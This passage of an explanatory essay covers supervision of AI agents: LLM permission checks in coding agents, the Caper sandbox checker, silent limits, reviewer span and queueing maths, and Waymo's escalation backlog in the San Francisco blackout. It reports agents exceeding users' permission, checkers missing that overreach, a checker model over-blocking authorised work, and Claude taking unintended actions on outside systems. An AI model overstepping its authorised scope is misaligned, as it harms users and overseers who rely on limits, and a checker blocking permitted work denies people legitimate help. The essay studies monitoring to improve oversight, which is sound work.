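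In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests in November to find out why. They tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that nobody had stated. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention this.

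The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as files in the development area that belonged to a named person and project. They had the same checks judge the same actions again, with and without the sentence:

| | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
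|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checks. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted anything beyond them. Stronger checking models did not help in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to miss far less than Claude Code's usual checker, but only because it refused to answer in the second step, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another test, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

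These requests were vague by design, so the miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. There were also only 24 cases of overreach for Claude Code, and its check missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three separate occasions. The stated limits were complete and correct, but a busy user's might not be. Still, the results show that a second model can't judge what the user meant but didn't write down. The user usually knows whose files she wanted to delete, so a clarifying question at the start can help more than a better checker, and it interrupts her only once.

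Checks that read only the text of a command may also miss what it does when it runs. Wu and colleagues try to fix this with Caper, a system that takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox and records what happens. A second model then receives a short report of the effects, for example that a script meant to check a program's dependencies also read a file of passwords and tried to connect to the internet. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

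Wu and colleagues tested this on tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, whereas checks that read only the text tended to block both versions or neither. Caper works only while every effect stays inside the sandbox, so it blocks the network during the trial run. It can restore a deleted folder, but it can't send a customer an email as a trial and then undo it.

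None of these limits is complete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on outside organisations' systems, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

### Trust in limits that nobody sees

A silent limit spares the user an interruption, but it also hides the boundary that an approval request would have shown her. If the returns manager sees no problems for a month, the agent may have attempted nothing wrong, the limits may have stopped it from doing something wrong, or a bad refund may have gone through unnoticed.

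The difference matters when she decides whether to give the agent more freedom. Suppose the agent tried to pay 30 refunds above its €100 ceiling and the payment system rejected them all. The list of paid refunds would show none above €100, and she might raise the ceiling because of it. She would then be trusting the agent because the payment system had enforced the ceiling.

The evidence on how people react to silent limits is mostly anecdotal. Vorwerck says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block. One Gusto engineer said of auto mode, "When it stopped me, it made sense and explained why." Another said that seeing it block at the right time gave the team confidence to move quickly. Both were responding to blocks they could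 see, and their comments come from Anthropic's presentation of satisfied customers.

A safeguard that works unseen can also cause suspicion. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user had noticed a lot of activity by the reviewer in a usage chart. The user asked what triggered it, what it did, whether it counted against paid usage and how to switch it off. One user's questions don't show how common this is, but people who don't know what a safeguard does have little reason to keep it on.

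A record of blocked actions can restore some of the missing information without interrupting anyone. Codex keeps a list of up to ten recent refusals in each conversation. The user can approve one for a single retry, but Auto-review checks the retry and can still refuse it. YoloFS shows blocked attempts to open files alongside the changes awaiting review.

For the refund shop, a weekly summary would probably be enough, provided it shows which limit stopped each action. Thirty refunds rejected at the ceiling may mean that the agent misreads prices or that the ceiling is too low. An attempt to open the payroll records is more worrying, since nothing in the job requires it. A block by a second model may be a mistake. The manager should also check a sample of the actions that went through, because a list of blocked actions won't include harmful ones that every limit missed.

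Even people who like silent limits keep some approval requests. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his programming but reads each comment on a colleague's code before the agent posts it. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. The Gusto engineer who praised the explanations still checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

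Approval requests for messages resemble what the students in the OpenClaw study wanted when the agent emailed a professor. A second model may recognise that an email leaks a password, but it can't tell whether the sender wants to apologise. On live systems, a possible error can be large enough to make a review worthwhile even when the agent is almost always right.

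## How many agents can one person answer for?

However well silent limits work, some requests still reach a person, and she can answer only so many in an hour. The number of agents she can cover, her span of supervision, is

N = u ÷ (r × t)

where u is the share of her time that she spends on requests, r the number of requests each agent sends per hour, and t the hours she needs for each one.

An agent that performs 200 actions an hour and escalates 2% of them sends four requests an hour. If each request takes three minutes to handle, the agent needs 12 minutes of someone's time every hour. A person who spends 80% of her time on requests, or 48 minutes an hour, can therefore cover four agents. If the agents escalate only 0.2% of their actions, she can cover 40.

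Faster agents don't increase the amount of work she can supervise. If each agent performed 400 actions an hour instead of 200, she could cover two agents instead of four, and the total would still be 800 actions an hour. To raise that total, the company has to lower the escalation rate or the time each request takes. A staff shortage alone doesn't justify a rate of 0.2%, because the right rate depends on what errors and reviews cost.

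### Managers, workers and robots

Economists use the same arithmetic to explain how firms are organised. In a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers deal with routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a manager, whose time limits how many workers she can support. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this model. If a worker solves a share z of problems alone, and each question takes the manager h times as long as a worker spends on a problem, then n workers keep her fully occupied when

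h × n × (1 − z) = 1

This is the span formula in different units. An agent that performs 200 actions an hour spends 18 seconds on each, so a three-minute answer takes as long as 10 actions, and h is 10. If 1 − z is 0.02, n is 5, which falls back to four if she keeps a fifth of her time free.

Ide and Talamàs assume that h is below 1, so helping takes less time than doing the job. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers the case where helping takes just as long. A person then handles no more problems with agents under her than she would alone. Having agents refer problems to her is worthwhile only if she is more likely to solve the problems they fail on than she is to solve an average problem. At the refund shop, this case would arise if the returns manager had to redo the whole claim each time the agent asked for help.

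The reviewer's knowledge also matters in this model. Suppose each agent solves 80% of its problems and answering a question takes 5% as long as a job. One person can then support 100 agents, which bring her 20 problems for every 100 jobs. If she can solve 95% of all problems, she solves 15 of those 20. A colleague who can solve 85% is just as busy but solves only five.

If the agents improve and solve 90% of their problems alone, her span doubles to 200 agents. They still bring her 20 problems, but now she can solve only 10 of them, because the easier ones no longer reach her. So a wider span doesn't mean the person at the top is more useful.

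Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce. In their model, autonomous agents mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, who can apply their knowledge to hard cases from many agents. Total output is also higher than with AI that can only advise people. But the model's workers always know when they can't solve a problem, whereas real agents are often overconfident. A supervisor may therefore be responsible for mistakes that no agent brought to her.

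*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a similar ratio to estimate how many robots one person can control. It divides the time a robot works usefully after a command by the time the person needs to deal with it. An agent that needs three minutes of help every 15 minutes has a fan-out of five.

Their work with simulated search robots suggests that the simple ratio is too optimistic for large groups. The person has to decide which robot needs help next, remember what it was doing, solve its problem and give the command. The first two steps take longer as the group grows. If each extra agent added three seconds to every request, a person who could otherwise cover 40 agents would manage only 27, though someone with four agents would hardly notice the delay.

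Trust also affects how many agents one person can cover. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could run without attention, but their figures were consistently higher than the times in actual use. People saw trouble coming and redirected robots early. They also gave the robots shorter goals because they did not trust them to sort out small problems. A returns manager who keeps checking on her agents without being asked will cover fewer of them than the formula predicts.

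### Waiting for an answer

The span formula leaves out waiting. Suppose requests arrive at random and one person answers them in order, with most answers short and a few long. The average wait before she starts on a request is

wait = t × u ÷ (1 − u)

With three-minute requests, that is 12 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. The table uses agents that escalate 0.2% of their actions:

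| Share of time busy | Agents covered | Average wait | Time to clear 40 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 4.5 minutes | 5 hours |
| 80% | 40 | 12 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 47 | 57 minutes | 40 hours |

Going from 40 agents to 47 increases the work done by less than a fifth but makes the wait almost five times as long. The last column assumes that 40 extra requests arrive at once while ordinary ones keep coming. She can answer 20 requests an hour, so when ordinary requests take up 80% of her time, she can answer only four of the extra ones each hour.

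The formula assumes that some requests take longer to handle than others. If every request took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long. The formula also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. This is wrong for agents that pause until they get an answer, because a paused agent sends no more requests. With four such agents, the average wait falls from 12 minutes to about 2, but with 40 it falls only to about 7, because many agents are still sending requests while others wait.

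The company loses work as a result. Each of the four agents spends a quarter of its time waiting for an answer or getting one, compared with 6% for each of the 40. Adding two agents to the four would raise the share of time the supervisor is busy from 60% to 81%, but on average only one more agent would be working at any moment.

Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. If two reviewers each have their own queue and are busy 80% of the time, requests wait 12 minutes on average. If both take requests from a single queue, the wait is about 5 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

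Requests often arrive together because they share a cause. If the payment provider goes down, all 40 agents may stop and send a request within a minute. Answering them one by one, at three minutes each, would keep the last agent waiting almost two hours. If the supervisor sees that the requests all concern the same fault, she can answer them with a single decision.

### The San Francisco power cut

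On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars wait for a reply, which usually comes promptly.

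The first traffic lights failed at about noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic, not dark traffic lights. An account of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis but appears to confuse stops with cars.

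The cars handled most junctions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The company acknowledged that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and that slow answers had sometimes added to congestion. It had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. They had worked in smaller outages, when fewer cars requested them at once.

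Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate how close its staff are to their limit on an ordinary day. Other companies' staffing can't serve as a comparison either, because *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often people step in.

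Waymo's most important change was probably a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout. With that context, the cars there send fewer requests, so one decision replaces many separate confirmations. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can act sooner. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives described a new system for prioritizing problems. They also said they had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

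City officials were angry, partly because they couldn't reach anyone at the company. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor, by contrast, reached a Waymo executive almost immediately. According to SFCTA, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

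Waymo apologised, but some members of the city's legislature were not satisfied. One of them, Myrna Melgar, told KQED that the company's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Many members of the public spoke against Waymo at the hearing, though they also had other complaints, and people who attend such hearings are not a representative sample. The hearing also took place a day after a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Texas.

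Waymo's secrecy made things worse. At a regulator's meeting in January, the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, and some of the audience laughed, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later. It could point to far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but this did little to reassure officials worried about the next emergency.

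### What an escalation path needs at scale

An escalation path needs a default for when nobody answers in time, and the right default depends on what harm waiting could do. A refund can safely stay unpaid for a day, but a car waiting in a junction may block an ambulance. Several of the companies in Markey's report design their cars to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars can pull over if they lose the connection. During the power cut, the staff were still connected but slow to answer, so a default is needed for slow answers as much as for lost connections.

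Sometimes a good default is to carry out part of the action. If nobody replies about the €140 coffee machine within two hours, the refund agent could refund the €100 it is allowed to and hold the other €40. The shop should still count these payments towards the daily total, because fraudsters may notice that large claims get paid when staff are busy.

The path also needs an order of priority. A standard scheduling rule is to start with the request that has the highest cost of delay per minute of review. Suppose one request costs $60 for each hour of delay and takes three minutes to answer, while another costs $30 an hour and takes one minute. The one-minute request should go first, because the other's one-minute wait costs $1, while the reverse order would mean a three-minute wait costing $1.50.

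The agent often can't tell how much harm its delay is causing. A stopped car may not recognise that a fire engine needs to pass, but the firefighters know. People outside the company therefore need their own way to reach someone, and it should not fail when the main queue does. Waymo told the city that the surge in its cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. A 2024 state law gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

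Requests can also depend on each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes in a comment on the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. A system that treats every request as independent can't work out that order. The same problem arises with software agents if one is waiting for another to finish.

Spare capacity determines how quickly a backlog clears. A person who is busy 60% of the time clears the 40 extra requests twice as fast as someone who is busy 80% of the time. In robotics, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. A company can use quiet periods productively by giving reviewers work that they can drop, such as auditing old cases. It can also train colleagues to help during a surge.

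The company can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre if needed. During a courier strike, the refund shop could similarly pause claims that are likely to need approval and tell customers how long they will wait.

Reviewers also have to know enough to decide the requests they receive. Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that kind of task, and sends the most complex ones to a specialist team in the United States. Answering quickly doesn't make up for a lack of this knowledge. Markey's report cites a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

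But specialisation can make requests wait longer. If one of two reviewers can judge only warranty disputes and the other only damaged parcels, they can't share a queue, and the average wait goes from about 5 minutes back up to 12. It therefore helps if most reviewers can handle most requests, with a specialist on call for the rest.

### Can people keep up with thousands of agents?

Many security specialists doubt it. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, warns that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval isn't always advisable. The span formula can test this claim. Consider 5,000 agents that each perform 200 actions an hour:

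| Actions that reach a person | Time for each | Agents per person | People needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 seconds | 1.4 | about 3,500 |
| 2% | 3 minutes | 4 | 1,250 |
| 0.2% | 3 minutes | 40 | 125 |
| 0.03% | 3 minutes | 267 | 19 |

The claim is right about approving every action. Even if each approval took ten seconds, the company would need more than two people for every three agents, and they would soon approve actions without reading them. But the claim is wrong if it means that people can't handle rare exceptions. The 0.03% in the last row is the rate at which Codex sent requests to its user in OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, after a sandbox and an automated reviewer had handled the rest. At that rate, 19 people could answer the requests, although the automated reviewer would miss some harmful actions.

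A company can double its agents without doubling its reviewers by improving the agents, writing clearer instructions or grouping requests that have the same cause.

Being responsible for an agent also involves more than answering its requests. A person with 40 agents sees 16 of the 8,000 actions they perform each hour. If she also audits one action in 1,000, at three minutes each, her span falls from 40 agents to 26. At an escalation rate of 0.03%, the same audit would cut her span from 267 agents to 61, and she would spend most of her time on audits.

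Audits don't have to grow with the number of agents, however. If the agents all run the same model and do the same kind of work, a random sample of 3,000 actions without an error is good evidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, whether the company has 50 agents or 5,000. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare disaster, so hard limits are still necessary.

### Estimating the workload in advance

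Before it deploys an agent, a company can use its own records to estimate how many requests to expect. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) do this with 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. Each case runs from the order to the payment of the invoice and has about six recorded steps. For every situation in the records, such as a high-value order whose invoice has just arrived, they count which steps came next and how often.

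The agent escalates if any of three conditions holds:

- The situation appears fewer than 50 times in the records.
- The amounts involved are too large.
- The next step is too hard to predict. They measure this in bits, where one bit is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely steps, and two bits as a choice between four.

The expected cost of a case is then

cost = a × T + (b − a) × E + λ × M

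where T is the number of decisions in the case, E the number the agent escalates and M the number it gets wrong on its own. An autonomous decision costs a, an escalated one costs b, and each mistake costs λ.

With the limit at two bits, the agent could take 72.2% of the steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases would finish without a person. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, those figures fall to 53.3% and 7.1%. A company that looks only at steps could think a process is mostly autonomous when nearly every case still has to wait for somebody.

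Pal and Bhattacharya then tested a simple simulated agent on the most recent fifth of the cases. It learned from the earlier ones and always chose the most common next step:

| Limit on uncertainty | Escalations per case | Autonomous steps that matched the records | Cases with no wrong autonomous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% |

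At three minutes per escalation, a person who is busy 80% of the time could support about five cases an hour under the strictest limit and eight under the loosest. But the loosest limit leads to about 0.6 more wrong steps per case. If an escalation costs $2, switching from the strictest limit to the loosest saves $2.24 per case, which is worthwhile only if a wrong step costs less than about $3.70. Most purchasing mistakes probably cost more than that.

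The accuracy figures are a poor guide to current AI agents, because the simulated agent only copied common patterns and didn't read any documents. The researchers also counted a step as wrong whenever it differed from what people had done, even if the step would have been acceptable, and assumed that escalated steps were always right. The formula leaves out the cost of delay, which a company should add, especially if its reviewers are already busy.

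The records are more useful for showing where requests will come from. Much of the difference between the 1.5-bit and two-bit limits comes from 33 types of situation. They made up 13.4% of decisions in the recent cases, but 69.1% of those cases included at least one. Most involved creating an order, recording a delivery or recording an invoice. A company short of reviewers could start with these situations, find out what its staff know that the agent doesn't, and give the agent that information before letting it decide alone.
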